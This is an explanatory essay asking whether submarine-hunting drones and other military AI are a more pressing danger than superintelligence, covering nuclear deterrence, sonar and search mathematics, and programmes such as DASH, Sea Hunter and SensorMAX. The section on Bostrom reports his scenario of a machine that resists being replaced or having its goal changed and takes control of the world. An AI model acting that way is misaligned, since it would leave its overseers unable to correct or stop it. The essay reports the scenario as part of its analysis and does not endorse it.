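# Are submarine-hunting drones and other near-term military AI a more pressing danger than superintelligence?

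## Where does the comparison come from?

The comparison between submarine-hunting drones and superintelligence comes from a review of *Superintelligence*, a book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. The word means AI that greatly exceeds human performance in almost every field of thought, and Bostrom argues that it could destroy humanity. Edward Moore Geist (2015), a historian then working on nuclear security at Stanford University, reviewed the book for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a magazine about nuclear weapons and other man-made threats. His review, *Is artificial intelligence really an existential threat to humanity?*, appeared on 30 July 2015. Geist thought Bostrom was worried about the wrong machines, and he told policymakers to look instead at drones for hunting submarines, a project of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which develops new technology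 for the US military. TRANSCEND Media Service (2015), a peace-studies news site, reprinted the review under the same title that August.

### What Geist claimed

The review contains three claims that are easy to run together.

One of Geist's arguments is that superintelligence is technically implausible. He wrote that Bostrom was offering "a solution that will not work to a problem that probably does not exist". He based this on the history of AI research, chiefly the finding that extra knowledge and computing power bring diminishing returns. He thought this history left human-level AI possible but made a sudden leap from there to an unstoppable machine unlikely. Near the start he says that the problem "probably" does not exist, but later he makes the much stronger claim that superintelligence is "a practical impossibility".

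Geist also claimed that the AI of 2015 could already make nuclear dangers worse. He thought AI could have devastating economic, strategic and political effects with little or no progress beyond self-driving cars. He gave submarine-hunting drones one sentence, writing that they "threaten to upend longstanding geostrategic assumptions in the near future", but did not say which assumptions or how. He concluded that AI does not have to be smarter than people to threaten their survival, because it only has to "make the technologies behind familiar 20th-century existential threats faster, cheaper, and more deadly".

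Finally, Geist recommends that policymakers not worry about superintelligence. He argues that the resources going into the "AI safety" research Bostrom proposed would do more good against the existential risks that already exist. One example of such funding was the $10 million that the entrepreneur Elon Musk had just given for research on keeping AI beneficial.

Some of these claims can be true even if others are false. The drones would be just as dangerous if superintelligence turned out to be quite possible. Someone can agree with Geist about the drones and still want to fund AI safety, because both dangers can be real. The recommendation follows easily only if superintelligence is close to impossible. If it is merely unlikely, the recommendation depends on how unlikely it is and what the same money would achieve elsewhere. Geist gave no estimate of either.

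### Why submarines matter so much

Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to attack by making the likely consequences too severe. Between nuclear powers, the consequence is retaliation, which is possible only if some weapons survive the opponent's attack. A country that can still hit back with nuclear weapons after a first attack has a second strike. When both sides have one, neither can expect to gain from a large nuclear attack. This is the logic of mutual assured destruction, which the Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) traces to the late 1950s. Military planners have nonetheless continued to consider the disarming strike, an attack meant to destroy an opponent's nuclear weapons before the opponent can use them.

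Strategic stability is the condition in which no nuclear power has reason to strike first, even in a crisis. A country might strike first because it hopes to disarm its enemy, or because it fears its own weapons will be destroyed if it waits. Both reasons are weaker when each side's weapons are hard to destroy.

Land-based missiles and bombers are vulnerable because an enemy can find out where they are. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, point out that one incoming missile with several warheads can destroy the missiles in up to ten silos, which may push leaders to launch early in a crisis. Bombers on the ground are also exposed. In 2025 Ukrainian drones damaged several of Russia's long-range bombers, and Kristensen and Korda estimate that the fleet shrank from about 67 aircraft to about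 60.

A missile submarine (SSBN) is a nuclear-powered submarine that carries long-range nuclear missiles and survives by staying hidden. An attacker who cannot find it cannot include it in a disarming strike, so its owner has time during a crisis to check whether a warning of attack is real, and can still retaliate later. France, Russia, Britain and the United States all adopted such submarines early, arguing that their relative safety from surprise attack made for stability. But missiles fired from near an opponent's coast arrive much sooner than missiles fired from another continent, so a submarine that reassures its owner may alarm the opponent.

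Six countries operate missile submarines. The table gives Kristensen and Korda's estimates for January 2026. "Stockpile" covers every warhead available for military use, including those in storage, but not retired ones awaiting dismantlement.

| Country | Missile submarines | Warheads for their missiles | Total stockpile | Share of stockpile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 14 | 1,895 | 3,700 | 51% |
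| Russia | 13 | 928 | 4,400 | 21% |
| Britain | 4 | 120 | 225 | 53% (the rest in storage) |
| France | 4 | 240 | 290 | 83% |
| China | 6 | 72 | 620 | 12% |
| India | 3 | 12 | 190 | 6% |

The stockpile figures understate how much the two largest powers rely on the sea, because many of their other warheads are in storage. Of the 1,770 warheads the United States has deployed on missiles or at bases, about 970 (55%) are on submarines. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* on American strategic forces puts the number at around 1,000, using treaty counting rules. Russia has about 704 of its 1,796 deployed warheads (39%) on submarines.

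Britain can deliver nuclear weapons only by submarine until its planned F-35A aircraft take on a nuclear role in the early 2030s. It keeps at least one of its four boats at sea at all times, with roughly 40 warheads aboard. The others spend much of their time in port or in overhaul, so on an ordinary day Britain's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack may depend on a single submarine staying hidden. France also has four boats, with one in overhaul at any given time, but it has about 50 warheads for aircraft as well.

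China and India depend much less on submarines than Britain does, because they keep most of their warheads for land-based missiles and aircraft. China's six boats now patrol almost continuously, and American officials have privately suggested that they may carry nuclear warheads on these patrols. India may have begun to send a single armed boat on occasional patrols. A reliable way of finding submarines would threaten all of Britain's deterrent but only a small part of India's.

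The other three nuclear powers have no missile submarines in this sense. Israel has five diesel-electric submarines that might carry nuclear cruise missiles. Pakistan is developing a cruise missile for launch at sea. North Korea has tested ballistic missiles designed for submarines but does not appear to have put one into service.

This is the background to Geist's one sentence about drones. The assumption at risk is presumably that nobody can reliably find these submarines. If cheap drones could find them, the weapons that countries count on to survive a first attack might be destroyed in one, and countries would again have reasons to strike first.

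Horowitz (2026) argues in the Texas National Security Review that the more confident nuclear powers are in their ability to retaliate, the less likely they are to adopt AI in ways that could speed escalation beyond human control. Horowitz calls this judgement provisional because there is little experience to go on. If it is right, a government that feared for its submarines might automate more of its nuclear operations, so an advance in submarine hunting could raise the risk of uncontrolled escalation even if no submarine were sunk.

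Geist has since become more doubtful that AI will strip away this protection, or that drones will soon upend old assumptions. Lin (2025), in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, reviews Geist's 2023 book of the same name, in which Geist argues that more sensor data and better computers will not by themselves expose hidden nuclear forces, because the countries that own those forces will respond with countermeasures, and AI may help them more than it helps the hunters. Geist, in *Deterrence under uncertainty*, still holds that AI could have a huge effect on strategic stability even if retaliatory forces stay safe. He has also kept the other half of the comparison. RAND's *Edward Geist* page lists among his work a 2025 report called *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do*.

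### What Bostrom argued

Bostrom expects machines to eventually far surpass people in general intelligence. As Geist sets out the argument, a machine at roughly human level could improve its own design, the improved machine could do the same, and each round would make the next one easier. Bostrom calls this an intelligence explosion and thinks it could be over in days, or even minutes. Nothing guarantees that the resulting machine would care about people, because almost any degree of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. In his best-known example, a machine with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible converts the whole Earth into paperclips, without malice or even consciousness. It would also stop people from replacing it or changing its goal. Its rapid gains would probably give it what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to take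 control of the world. People would therefore have to give the machine the right goals before the explosion began, and they would probably get only one attempt. Failure here is usually called misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users intend.

Geist thought the scenario preposterous, but other readers took it seriously. Brundage (2015), in the journal Futures, judged the book clearer, more rigorous and more comprehensive than any earlier work on long-term AI risk, and the New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) noted that this "dense meditation" had become a Times best-seller. Two years after publishing Geist's review, the Bulletin published the opposite case in Torres (2017), *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*.

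### What "more pressing" means

A danger can be pressing in five ways, and people who focus on different ones will often rank the same two dangers differently.

Geist relied heavily on how soon each danger could arrive. The drones were a matter for "the near future", and superintelligence, if it came at all, was not. But urgency also depends on how long the preparations take. A flood that is thirty years off is urgent today if the dam takes thirty years to build. Bostrom argues along these lines, since on his account nobody can fix the machine's goals after the intelligence explosion has started.

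Both dangers depend on several things going wrong in turn. For submarines, someone has to become able to find them, a government has to believe that its own or its enemy's are at risk, and that belief has to lead it to launch a nuclear attack in a crisis. For superintelligence, someone has to build it, its goals have to be wrong, and it has to become too powerful to stop. The final disaster is less likely than any single step, and it is easy to mistake the chance of one step, such as drones detecting submarines, for the chance of the whole disaster.

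Torres defines an existential threat as anything that could cause human extinction or the irreversible decline of civilisation. Bostrom's scenario meets that definition because such an outcome is part of the scenario. A nuclear war could kill a vast number of people without meeting it, so the comparison depends heavily on how much worse extinction is than a catastrophe that leaves survivors.

Tractability is how far extra effort would reduce a danger. A danger with a lower expected death toll can be the better one to work on if it is more tractable. As an invented example, suppose one danger has a 1 in 100 chance of killing a billion people and another has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing eight billion. Multiplying chance by deaths gives an expected toll of 10 million for the first and 8 million for the second. If a year of extra work would cut the first danger by one hundredth or the second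 by one tenth, it would save 100,000 lives on average if spent on the first and 800,000 if spent on the second.

The first few people to work on a problem usually achieve more than the ten-thousandth, so a neglected danger may deserve the next researcher even if it is not the largest. In *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), published within weeks of Geist's review, the charity evaluator GiveWell looked at who was already working on the problem. Apart from Musk's $10 million, it found a few small institutes, the two best known with budgets of about $1 million a year each. Geist wanted to move resources from superintelligence to older dangers, but very few resources were going to superintelligence in 2015.

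## How is a hidden submarine found and followed?

Anti-submarine warfare is the work of finding, following and, in war, destroying submarines. It is strategic when the targets are missile submarines, but most of it is meant to protect warships, merchant ships and coasts from diesel-electric submarines and from attack submarines (SSNs), which are nuclear-powered and built to hunt ships and other submarines.

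*Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) breaks the hunt into stages. The hunter has to bring a sensor near the submarine (search), notice it against the background (detection), work out where it is (localisation), establish what it is (identification) and keep this information up to date (tracking). To be able to destroy a missile submarine at short notice, a navy needs every stage to work. A detection on its own soon becomes outdated, because a submarine moving at 10 km/h can be more than 200 km away a day later.

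### Sonar

Seawater blocks radar within a few centimetres to about 100 metres, according to *Climate Change and Military Power*, a study of submarine detection in a warming ocean. Sound can travel tens or hundreds of kilometres underwater, and sometimes thousands, so navies hunt submarines mainly with sonar. They rely less on radar, lasers and magnetic detectors.

Passive sonar uses hydrophones (underwater microphones) to pick up the noise of a submarine's machinery and propeller without revealing the listener. It works best at low frequencies, which weaken least as they travel, and it can detect a noisy submarine from tens or even hundreds of kilometres away. Modern submarines are so quiet that it often detects them only at very short range. In 2009 a British missile submarine, HMS Vanguard, and a French one, Le Triomphant, collided in the Atlantic.

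Active sonar sends out a pulse of sound, or ping, and listens for the echo. Sound travels through seawater at about 1,500 metres per second, so an echo that returns after eight seconds comes from something 6 km away. This works even if the submarine makes no noise, and it usually detects the quietest boats from further away than passive sonar does.

But the ping also reveals the hunter. The sound travels one way to reach the submarine, but it must also travel back to be useful to the hunter, and only part of it is reflected. If sound spread out evenly in all directions, doubling the distance would cut the ping's strength at the submarine to a quarter and the echo's strength at the hunter to a sixteenth. A submarine can therefore hear an active sonar from much further away than the sonar can detect the submarine, which gives its crew time to avoid the hunter. A navy guarding its own coast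 may not mind being heard. It can also put the sound source in one place and silent receivers in others, so that an intruder hears the ping but does not know where the receivers are.

Engineers use the sonar equation to predict whether a passive sonar will detect a target. The quantities are in decibels, a scale on which each 10 decibels is a factor of ten in power. Detection succeeds if

SL − TL − NL + AG + PG ≥ DT

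- SL (source level) is the noise the submarine makes.
- TL (transmission loss) is the strength the sound loses on its way.
- NL (noise level) is the background noise where the sonar is.
- AG (array gain) is the benefit of using many hydrophones to listen in one direction.
- PG (processing gain) is the benefit of computer processing that separates the signal from the noise.
- DT (detection threshold) is how far the signal must stand out before the system reports a target.

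Submarine designers try to reduce the noise a submarine makes (source level, SL). The sea largely determines how much of that sound is lost on the way to the sensor (transmission loss, TL) and how much background noise there is (NL). Better sensors and computing can improve array gain (AG), processing gain (PG) and the detection threshold (DT). Under some conditions, losing a few decibels cuts the chance of detection from 90% to 50%, or halves the detection range.

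Conditions in the sea often vary by much more than that. East of the Chinese island of Hainan, a small change in direction can alter how much a sound weakens as it travels by 20 to 30 decibels, a factor of 100 to 1,000. In the deep South China Sea, background noise can vary by a factor of 100 between winter and summer.

Speed also affects detection, because a slow submarine is quieter. Stefanick cites a Chinese naval study of the Miyako Strait, a passage about 250 km wide between the East China Sea and the Pacific. It estimated that a US hydrophone array towed behind a ship would detect a fast Chinese submarine at 3 to 49 km but a slow one at only 1 to 6 km. For a large array on the seabed, the estimates were 50 to 90 km for a fast submarine and 5 to 63 km for a slow one. Missile submarines can spend their patrols moving slowly, so the estimates for slow submarines matter most here.

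### Search

The mathematics of searching comes from anti-submarine warfare. Richardson's *Search Theory* (1986) traces it to a US Navy research group in the Second World War, where Bernard Koopman and his colleagues had worked out many of the basic ideas by spring 1942. Rescue services now use the same mathematics to look for people adrift at sea, and the U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996) explains it for rescuers.

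A sensor's sweep width describes how much sea it effectively searches as it moves. If a sensor always detected submarines within a certain distance and never detected them beyond it, its sweep width would be the width of the strip it covered. Real sensors have no such sharp cutoff, so their sweep width also accounts for the chance of detection. For example, a sonar with a 50% chance of detecting any submarine in a strip 20 km wide, and no chance outside it, has a sweep width of 10 km.

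If the submarine stayed still, a searcher with the ideal sensor could go up and down in parallel lines, as if mowing a lawn, and would be certain to find it after one full sweep. A moving submarine may wander into water that the searcher has already covered. Neat lines then lose much of their advantage, and the usual model treats the search as random:

P = 1 − exp(−vWt/A)

P is the chance that the searcher has detected the submarine by time t, v is the searcher's speed, W is its sweep width, and A is the area where the submarine might be. Exp(x) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power x.

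The formula comes from dividing the searcher's path into n short pieces. The searcher sweeps a total area of vWt, or vWt/n on each piece. The chance that the submarine is in the strip swept on any one piece is vWt/(nA), so the chance of missing it there is 1 − vWt/(nA). The chance of missing it on every piece is (1 − vWt/(nA))ⁿ, which approaches exp(−vWt/A) as n grows.

One full sweep takes A/(vW) hours and gives a 63% chance of detection. Reaching 95% takes about three times as long and 99% about 4.6 times as long, but the chance never reaches 100%.

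Suppose a submarine is somewhere in 1,000,000 km² of sea, an area about the size of Egypt. Each searcher moves at 10 km/h and has a sweep width of 10 km, so it covers 100 km² an hour.

| Full sweeps | Chance of detection | Time for one searcher | Time for 100 searchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 10,000 hours | 100 hours |
| 2 | 86% | 20,000 hours | 200 hours |
| 3 | 95% | 30,000 hours | 300 hours |
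| 4.6 | 99% | 46,000 hours | 460 hours |

To have a 95% chance of finding the submarine, one searcher needs almost three and a half years, while 100 searchers need less than two weeks. Cheap underwater drones, uncrewed vehicles that steer themselves for some or all of a mission, could therefore matter a lot. The US Navy had only 50 attack submarines in 2022 for all its work around the world, so it could not send 100 of them to one sea, but it might be able to send 100 drones. The drones would not need good sonar, because in this formula ten searchers with a sweep width of 1 km are as good as one with a sweep width of 10 km.

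Stefanick considers a more realistic case in which ten American attack submarines search for five missile submarines in 3 million km², roughly the area he assumes for either Russian or Chinese patrols. His assumptions favor the hunters, who have a sweep width of 20 km, face no interference, and already know which fifth of the area each missile submarine is in. They would need 63 days to find all five if the targets stayed still. If the targets moved, the hunters would have about a 10% chance of finding all five within 60 days. After about 180 days, they would have a 95% chance of having found any particular one and a 77% chance of having found all five.

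The random-search formula assumes that the submarine is equally likely to be anywhere, but a hunter may have helpful information, such as when it left port or which routes it has to use. Richardson shows that if a target is most likely to be near one point, the best plan is to search a circle around that point and gradually widen it, searching the most likely water repeatedly. This plan depends on the hunter's guess being right. *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (2026) gives examples in which the best plan according to the searcher's estimates does not give the best true chance of detection.

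The formula leaves out other factors that help the submarine. The crew may hear the hunter and move away, but the formula assumes that they move without reacting. It also gives the sonar a fixed sweep width, although conditions in the sea keep changing. Dividing the time by 100 assumes that all 100 drones have the endurance to keep searching and the communications to avoid duplicating one another's work. Forrest (1987) points out in *Notes on Search, Detection and Localization Modeling* that the standard model also allows no time for dealing with false alarms.

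### Missed detections and false alarms

In a false alarm, a sensor reports a target where there is only noise or another object. In a missed detection, the submarine is there but the system reports only noise. Both errors are unavoidable because the sea's noise fluctuates and sometimes resembles a submarine.

Even a small error rate produces many false alarms, because a sonar system may have to decide thousands or millions of times an hour whether a sound is a target. At a million decisions an hour and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, it would report ten false contacts an hour. The single searcher in the table would come across the submarine about once in 10,000 hours on average, so it would report about 100,000 false contacts for every real encounter.

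How much this slows the search depends on how long each contact takes to check. If it takes ten seconds, the delay is trivial. If it takes half an hour, each hour of searching creates five hours of checking, and the whole search takes six times as long.

The operator can reduce false alarms by raising the detection threshold, but the sonar will then miss more submarines. A simple model in Forrest shows how much. Noise makes the sonar's readings vary around an average in a bell-shaped (normal) distribution, and a submarine raises that average. If T is the threshold and s is the amount by which the submarine raises the average, both measured in standard deviations of the noise, then

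chance of a false alarm = 1 − Φ(T)

chance of detection = 1 − Φ(T − s)

where Φ(x) is the chance that a normally distributed reading is less than x standard deviations above its average.

Suppose the submarine raises the average by five standard deviations. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, the sonar has a 77% chance of detecting it on each look. Raising the threshold until the false-alarm rate is 1 in 10 million would reduce the ten false contacts an hour to one every ten hours, but it would also lower the chance of detection to 42%. If a quieter submarine raised the average by only 2.5 standard deviations, the chance of detecting it at the original threshold would be about 4%.

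Listening for longer helps, because random noise tends to average out while a steady signal does not. But in Forrest's model for a weak signal of unknown form, a submarine that emits a tenth as much sound power takes 100 times as long to detect equally well. By then it may have moved out of range. Longer hydrophone arrays also help, but carrying them takes larger vehicles, and towing them takes more careful steering.

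### Finding the position

Passive sonar usually gives only the direction of a sound, or at best a rough distance as well. Even a series of directions may not be enough to locate the submarine.

A hunter that is not moving cannot tell from directions alone whether a submarine is near and slow or far away and fast. Suppose one submarine starts 5 km east of the hunter and travels north at 5 km/h, while another starts 10 km east and travels north at 10 km/h. Both are always in the same direction from the hunter. After an hour, for example, both are exactly north-east.

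The same problem arises if the hunter moves in a straight line at a constant speed, however many directions it records. Forrest shows that the hunter has to change its course or speed to get a unique answer. It also needs at least four readings, because there are four unknowns, two for the submarine's position and two for its velocity. Even then, the calculation assumes that the submarine has kept a steady course and speed throughout.

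Another way to find the distance is to listen from two places. After an hour in the example, a second listener 2 km north of the first would hear the near submarine at 59 degrees east of north and the far one at 51 degrees. But the two listeners have to share what they hear, and underwater messages can be overheard. One ping from an active sonar would give the distance immediately, but it would also warn the submarine.

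### Identification

Searchers sometimes have to track an object before they can identify it. The U.S. Coast Guard distinguishes detection, which is knowing that something is there, from recognition, which is knowing what it is. Its example is the radar that the International Ice Patrol uses to look for icebergs. The radar also detects ships, so the operators look at each object at least twice to work out its course and speed, and they identify the ships by how they move.

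Submarines also sound different from one another, and during the Cold War the US Navy learned to recognise individual Soviet boats by their noise. Today a hunter may have to tell a missile submarine from an attack submarine, a merchant ship or a decoy. A simple decoy can play a recording of a real submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. Stefanick notes that shallow water makes such decoys more convincing at long range, because it removes the high frequencies that would help distinguish them from real submarines. Russia's Rubin design bureau has advertised a large underwater drone called Surrogat that can imitate a submarine and has a range of about 1,400 km.

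### Trailing

Trailing means following one submarine continuously at close range, usually in secret. A hunter that never loses contact does not have to search for the submarine again.

In March 1978 the American attack submarine USS Batfish waited in the Norwegian Sea, about 200 miles north of the Arctic Circle, for the next Soviet missile submarine to come out of the Barents Sea. The U.S. Naval Institute's *ten years ago this would have gotten someone into trouble* (2009) reproduces an interview in which Batfish's commander described the operation. Batfish made contact on 17 March and began to follow the Soviet boat. Smithsonian Magazine's *Run Silent, Run Deep* reports that Batfish travelled 10,369 miles while the Soviet boat travelled 8,871, and that as far as anyone knows the Soviet crew never noticed. According to the Submarine Force Museum, the US Navy did not release details of such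 an operation until 2000.

Batfish covered about 17% more distance than its target, which is consistent with having to keep changing course when only the target's direction is known. A trailing vessel therefore has to be at least as fast as its target, and preferably faster, while staying too quiet to be heard, and it has to keep going for as long as the target does. Soviet submarines of the time were noisy enough for American boats to manage this. Stefanick argues that secret trailing by passive sonar is unreliable over long periods without an advantage in both quietness and speed. He thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain its Cold War lead in quietness over Russia or China.

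The easiest place to start trailing a submarine is just outside its home port, because no search is needed. Admiral David Jeremiah, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, recalled that during the Cold War the navy knew exactly where the Soviet missile submarines were, either in port or at sea with an American submarine behind them. But the submarine's owner can concentrate its own sensors and patrols near the port.

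### Tracking from scattered contacts

A navy that cannot stay close to a submarine can try to follow it by combining detections from many sensors. Each detection produces a contact report, which gives an estimated position and an area of uncertainty around it. Software links reports that could come from the same moving submarine into a track.

The area where a submarine could be grows quickly between contacts. If it can move at 10 km/h, it could be anywhere in a circle of about 310 km² an hour after the last contact, and about 11,000 km² after six hours. Suppose the sensors report one false contact per 1,000 km² at each look. The circle will usually contain no false contacts if the looks are an hour apart, but about 11 if they are six hours apart. The software then has to pick out the real contact from the false ones, if the sensors have detected the submarine at all. After three such looks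 there are about 1,700 possible paths (12 × 12 × 12).

Some of the wrong paths will look plausible, and the software can't tell them from the real track without better data. It may follow one and lose the submarine. Stefanick reports that above a certain density of false alarms, tracking software can fail even with unlimited computing power. The limit varies by system. Better software, including AI, cannot fully make up for sensors that take readings too rarely or produce too many false contacts.

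A navy can get more from the same sensors by combining their raw data before deciding whether there is a target. Several faint signals that mean little separately may together form a clear track. But raw data are far larger than short contact reports, and a network at sea may not have the capacity to send them. An enemy can also jam the network or cut its cables.

### When the hunter is also hunted

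Russia and China keep their missile submarines in bastions, defended sea areas near home. An attack submarine that enters a bastion to search for these submarines risks being found itself, and the risk grows the longer it searches.

Both searches can follow the random model. If the defenders detect the hunter at a rate a, and the hunter detects the missile submarine at a rate b, then

chance that the hunter is found first = a/(a + b)

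Each rate is the average number of detections per hour. In the earlier illustration, one hunter finds the submarine at a rate of 1 per 10,000 hours. Suppose the defenders scatter 50 sensors on the seabed, each able to detect the hunter within 1 km, giving each a sweep width of 2 km. A hunter moving at 10 km/h would pass within range of a sensor about once every 1,000 hours. The defenders' rate is then ten times the hunter's, so the chance that the hunter is found first is 10/11, or 91%. With five sensors, the hunter would be as likely to find the submarine first as to be found first.

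Sending more hunters does not change these odds for the first detection, because it also gives the defenders more targets. But a fleet can keep searching after it loses some of its hunters. If the defenders destroyed every hunter they detected, an attack submarine searching alone would have a 91% chance of being destroyed before it found anything. A fleet of 100 drones with the same sonar and the same risk of detection would lose about ten on average before one of them found the submarine, and the chance of losing all 100 first would be less than 1 in 10,000. A navy might accept losing ten cheap drones, but hardly ten attack submarines. However, the defenders would know from the losses that a search was under way.

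A hunter is still in danger after it finds a missile submarine. The submarine can deliberately pass through an area where its own side has placed sensors, and anything trailing it must either follow and risk being detected or lose contact. Cold War analysts called this "delousing". The crew can do it as a routine precaution, without knowing whether they are being followed.

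## What have drones and AI added to the hunt so far?

When Geist wrote in 2015, DARPA had two projects that fit his description. The Distributed Agile Submarine Hunting programme (DASH) was developing sonar for the deep ocean, and the other was building an uncrewed ship to trail submarines. Since then, companies and navies have tested drones that listen for submarines, software that recognises their sounds, and an underwater drone that can fire a torpedo. The published results mostly concern whether the equipment works at sea, and there are few figures on how well it finds a submarine whose crew is trying to hide.

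### DARPA's two projects

DARPA began DASH because quiet submarines were becoming more common and cost little compared with the US Navy's existing ships. It planned to place small sonars near the deep seafloor and have them listen upwards. Background noise is lower at that depth, which reduces the noise level in the sonar equation without the expense of a larger array. Each sonar can cover a wide area of sea above it, much as a satellite covers a wide area of ground below, so DARPA called them "subullites". For shallow coastal waters, DARPA planned moving sensors that would detect submarines from above by means other than sound.

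The programme produced two prototypes. The Transformational Reliable Acoustic Path System (TRAPS) is a passive sonar that sits on the seafloor and detects the submarine. Submarine Hold at Risk (SHARK) is an underwater drone that would then track it with active sonar.

DARPA's *Distributed Agile Submarine Hunting (DASH) Program Completes Milestones* (2013) describes deep-water tests of TRAPS and SHARK. TRAPS sent its data by acoustic modem to a surface node, which relayed them by satellite. SHARK was tested for six days, including two dives to 4,450 metres for around 11 hours, according to Naval Technology. But DARPA had not yet integrated SHARK with its sonar or run several TRAPS units together, and it gave no detection ranges or false-alarm rates. DARPA's programme manager, Andy Coon, said it was "a gamble" to avoid larger and more complex arrays.

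The Navy kept funding TRAPS, and in 2019 it gave the defence company Leidos a $72.8 million contract for more prototypes, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Leidos gets Navy go-ahead to fabricate TRAPS deep-ocean sonar system prototypes* (2019). The same article still described SHARK as a vehicle in development. A U.S. Navy budget document lists money for making TRAPS more reliable and deploying a fourth major prototype, and Defense Daily's *Leidos Continues Submarine Detection Sonar Services Through TRAPS Award* says Leidos has fielded prototypes in support of Navy operations. So the part of DASH that reached the Navy is a fixed listening post, which can fill gaps between the Navy's permanent networks. The Navy's 2026 budget request, which HigherGov's *Integrated Surveillance System* summarises, still included money for prototypes of deep-water sensors.

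DARPA's other project was the Anti-Submarine Warfare Continuous Trail Unmanned Vessel (ACTUV), an uncrewed ship meant to trail submarines from the surface. It was designed to follow quiet diesel-electric submarines, according to Shephard's *Leidos runs at-sea testing for autonomous vessel prototype*. These can travel fast underwater only until their batteries run down, so a ship with enough speed and fuel might keep up with one. A missile submarine with a nuclear reactor doesn't have that limit, so even complete success with ACTUV would not have shown that a drone could trail one.

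Leidos built the ship, a 40-metre trimaran called Sea Hunter. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Robot Ship Moves Through System Tests*, it had a top speed of about 26 knots (48 km/h) and had to operate for 60 to 90 days without maintenance or human control. Most of the testing concerned navigation. Leidos ran some 22,000 scenarios in the laboratory, then put the software on a workboat, which steered itself along a busy 35-mile route on the Mississippi coast and back. In 2017 Sea Hunter passed three increasingly difficult tests on following the international rules for avoiding collisions.

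DARPA had already widened the ship's purpose. "We don't want ACTUV to be a one-trick pony," the programme manager said in AFCEA's *DARPA Christens New Sea Robot Vessel Sea Hunter* (2016). DARPA's *ACTUV “Sea Hunter” Prototype Transitions to Office of Naval Research* (2018) records the ship's handover to the Navy's research office and lists tests with several kinds of equipment, including gear for dealing with mines.

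Sea Hunter was still in use in 2026, when it took part in Rim of the Pacific (RIMPAC), a multinational naval exercise near Hawaii. Leidos (2026) reports that the ship sailed itself more than 2,000 nautical miles from Pearl Harbor to San Diego, and that another of these ships, Seahawk, had deployed with an aircraft carrier's group. The company's vessels and software have logged 14,000 hours of autonomous operation, so the steering problem looks solved, or nearly so, but holding sonar contact with a submarine for weeks is a different problem. Neither DARPA nor Leidos mentions Sea Hunter trailing a submarine in its account.

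### Recognising submarines by sound

The German company Helsing makes the SG-1 Fathom, a glider that listens for submarines and ships. A glider is an underwater drone that makes itself slightly heavier or lighter than the water around it, and its wings turn the sinking and rising into forward motion. This is quiet and uses very little power. Helsing says that a Fathom can patrol for up to three months and that a navy could deploy hundreds at a time (Gosselin-Malo, 2025, *AI company Helsing unveils swarming underwater surveillance drones*).

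Software called Lura sorts the sounds. Helsing trained it on recordings of ships and submarines. The company claims it can tell apart vessels of the same class, detect sounds ten times quieter than other AI models can, and work up to 40 times faster than people.

If "ten times quieter" means a tenth of the sound power, the gain is 10 decibels. If sound spreads evenly in all directions, a sensor could then detect the same submarine from about 3.2 times as far away (the square root of ten). This would be a large improvement, but Helsing compared Lura with other AI models, not with the sonar navies already use. The claim also means little without a false-alarm rate.

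The claim about speed could matter as much. If a person takes half an hour to check a false contact, software 40 times faster would take 45 seconds. At ten false contacts an hour, checking each hour's contacts would take seven and a half minutes instead of five hours, provided the software's answers were right. Helsing demonstrated the system in May 2025 at Portsmouth Naval Base in England. Gosselin-Malo reports no detection results from the demonstration, which was very different from a search for a quiet submarine in the open ocean.

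Another use of AI is to teach a sonar system new sounds during a mission. In July 2026 the US Navy and Lockheed Martin tried this at RIMPAC with a system called SensorMAX. Naval Today's *US Navy trials Lockheed Martin's AI-powered sub hunter* (2026) describes the procedure:

1. Two helicopters dropped sonobuoys, floating underwater microphones that send what they pick up back by radio.
2. SensorMAX monitored the sound and helped the crews identify targets.
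3. When the crews met a new target, operators on the ground labelled its sound and retrained the model.
4. They sent a small update back to the helicopters over an encrypted link.

Lockheed says that each round of retraining takes less than five minutes and that a crew can monitor eight sonobuoys at once, twice as many as before (Peck 2026, *US Navy tests AI-powered submarine hunter*). Neither article reports the number of detections, misses or false alarms, or how quiet the target was. The crews presumably knew there was something to find, whereas almost every contact in a search for a missile submarine would be false.

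Retraining also depends on somebody recording the new sound and working out what made it. SensorMAX could help a fleet recognise a submarine that one of its helicopters had already recorded, but it would help much less with the first detection of a missile submarine that had kept away from foreign microphones.

The US Navy is also adding AI to its permanent listening network. HigherGov's summary of the 2026 budget request describes work on using machine learning to detect and classify submarines. The work is on the processor that handles data from all the network's fixed and mobile systems. This may matter more than any of the drones because the network already has large arrays in place, but the details of the fixed part are secret.

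### Ships and weapons without crews

Surface drones avoid some of the difficulties of working underwater because they can run diesel engines and stay in radio contact. In November 2026 the Norwegian company Kongsberg Maritime proposed one called Arctic Hunter for Type 92, a Royal Navy anti-submarine programme. Fox and Lion's *Kongsberg Proposes Arctic Hunter Uncrewed Ship for Type 92* (2026) describes a ship adapted from a fishing vessel that would carry sonar from the British arm of the defence company Thales and run missions of up to 60 days.

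Kongsberg envisions ten of these ships west of the Bear Gap, the water between northern Norway and Bear Island. Russian submarines pass through this region when they leave the Barents Sea for the Atlantic, and USS Batfish waited roughly there in 1978. A missile submarine that stayed in its bastion in the Barents Sea would not go near the ships.

Arctic Hunter is still a design. On 11 November Kongsberg signed a memorandum with the British shipbuilder Balaena, which hopes to have ships ready for military equipment before the end of the decade, according to Marine Technology News' *Balaena, Kongsberg Team Up to Bring Arctic Hunter USV to Royal Navy* (2026). The Royal Navy has not chosen the ship, and Shephard's *Kongsberg Maritime and Thales UK team on Arctic Hunter Type 92 proposal* reports that the navy has not set a requirement or a timeline.

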